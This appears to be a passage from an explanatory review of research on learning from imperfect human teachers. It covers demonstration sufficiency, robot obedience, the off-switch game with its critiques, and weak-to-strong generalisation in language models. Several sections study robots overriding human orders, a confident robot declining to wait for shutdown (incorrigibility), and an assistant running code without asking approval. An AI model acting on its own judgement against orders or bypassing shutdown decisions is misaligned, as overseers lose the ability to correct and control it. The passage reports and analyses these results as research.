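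### Knowing when to stop asking

A robot can use the same bound to decide when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of demonstrations sufficient when

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

Normalized regret is the regret divided by the gap in expected return between the best policy and a random one, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than chance. A user can then ask for a normalized regret of at most 0.3, for example, with 95% confidence, without knowing the units of the reward.

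In a study with 11 people, the robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid and 25% in a driving task. Two simpler stopping rules needed between 45% and 69%. One waited until the robot's policy stopped changing, and the other until it matched demonstrations the robot had set aside. Participants gave the resulting policies slightly but not significantly higher ratings.

The robot also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from a simulated expert that chose states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative examples. If so, the robot benefited from their teaching even though it was a literal learner, meaning it did not assume that the examples were chosen to teach. In simulations, letting the robot choose the states reduced the number of demonstrations by only about 13%.

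These bounds come from the posterior, so their accuracy depends on the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum tested their method on demonstrators who chose a random action 20% of the time. The bounds were accurate with a rationality parameter between 1 and 10. With a parameter of 50, which treats the demonstrations as nearly perfect, they were often lower than the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that their robot wrongly stopped asking in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

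In the park example, suppose the grass is forbidden and the suboptimal walker slips onto it in the first walk a robot sees. A robot with the right model of her still gives "forbidden" a probability of 29%, so its 95% value-at-risk for the shortcut in the far corner is 0.99. A robot that assumes β = 3 gives "forbidden" a probability of only 0.9%, so even its 99% value-at-risk is zero. It therefore stops asking for demonstrations and takes the shortcut, losing 0.99 on every trip. Misjudging intent can produce the same false confidence, since a robot that mistakes a literal walker for a teacher may be certain of the rule after one walk.

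### When to obey an imperfect person

If a robot may be wrong about what people want, an obvious safeguard is to make it obey orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyzes the downside of this safeguard. In its model, a human who knows the reward gives the robot an order at each step. The robot doesn't know the reward, but it treats the orders as evidence about it and can obey or do something else. The human is Boltzmann-rational, so some of her orders are mistakes.

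If the robot's model is right, acting on the average of its posterior never does worse in expectation than obeying every order. The robot can always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to gain. If the human never makes a mistake, both approaches lead to the same actions. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

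Suppose the grass is forbidden, the robot is in the far corner, and the human wrongly orders it across the grass on 20% of trips. An obedient robot loses 0.20 per trip on average. A robot that has learned the rule ignores the wrong orders and loses nothing. But a robot that mistakenly believes the grass is permitted ignores the right orders and loses 0.99 on every trip, about five times as much as the obedient one.

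Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations with ten actions. A robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to the human could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did no lasting harm and made the robot more obedient. A missing feature makes sensible orders look like mistakes. For example, if a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model of the reward contains only a fixed weight on speed, medium is never the single best choice, so the car will ignore every request for it.

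Their test for this problem uses a robot that picks the reward that makes past orders most probable, without a prior. After a single order, such a robot agrees with the human whenever any reward in its model could make that order the best one. The robot obeys blindly for a trial period, ten orders in their experiment, and checks whether it would have agreed with each order if that order had been the first. If it would often have disagreed, its model probably lacks a feature, so it stays obedient. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test wouldn't catch a consistent bias, because a biased order can still be the best one under some other reward.

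### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the most important order a human can give a robot, the order to shut down, as a single decision. The robot has a plan worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as either alternative. A robot that thinks the plan could be either good or bad therefore strictly prefers to wait.

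Suppose the plan is worth 4 if it's good and −6 if it's bad, and the human makes the wrong decision equally often in both cases.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Best value without the human | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

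A confident robot puts up with very few human errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the plan, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises with the plan's value. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain or the human is a good judge of plans, and more reason to act alone when it has a strong opinion of the plan. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't wait, because the car knows what to do and the toddler would press the button at random.

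Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was less sure than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the incentive disappears if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's reward model. The last row of the table shows how this could happen. A robot that is wrongly certain its plan is good gains nothing by consulting someone who might stop it. Carey wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified piece of code working properly. The objection is strong because a robot with a mistaken model is the kind that people would need to switch off.

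Another reply, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In one example, an assistant has code that deletes files. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely.

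| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has, so her best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it's worth +2. This gives the pair an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore runs some code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

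Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. When she knows only some of it, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. Full communication would solve the problem, because the assistant could tell her which code it has. Without full communication, she may be unable to tell a helpful assistant that skips her approval from a faulty one. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that machines may sometimes refuse orders, but add that operators should sometimes overrule the refusal because machines can be wrong too.

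### Language models with weaker teachers

The robot in the obedience model can end up with better judgement than the person who instructs it. Researchers study a similar effect in language models, called weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original 2023 experiment, in which Burns and colleagues trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on a task using only the answers of a model at the level of GPT-2. The student recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could have reached with correct answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the student could have reached 90%, a student that scored 80% would have recovered two thirds of the gap.

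Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, investigated where a model's ability to surpass a weak supervisor comes from. They evaluated hundreds of checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of pre-training (its initial training on general text). The ability was absent early in pre-training and emerged later in a sharp transition. In their mathematical model, the student first improves and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

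More teaching can even do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large-scale studies in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore filters the labels first, using the teacher's internal activity to predict which answers are correct and training the student only on those.

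The weak teacher in these experiments resembles a suboptimal demonstrator because it answers as well as it can and doesn't adapt its answers to the student. Its bias limits how well the student can perform, much as an IRL learner can't remove an error that all its demonstrators share. But the student learns to give answers rather than infer a reward, and the researchers can measure its improvement because they know the correct answers. Researchers usually don't have correct answers for what a person wants, so these results are only weak evidence that a capable model would correctly infer the wishes of a less capable teacher.
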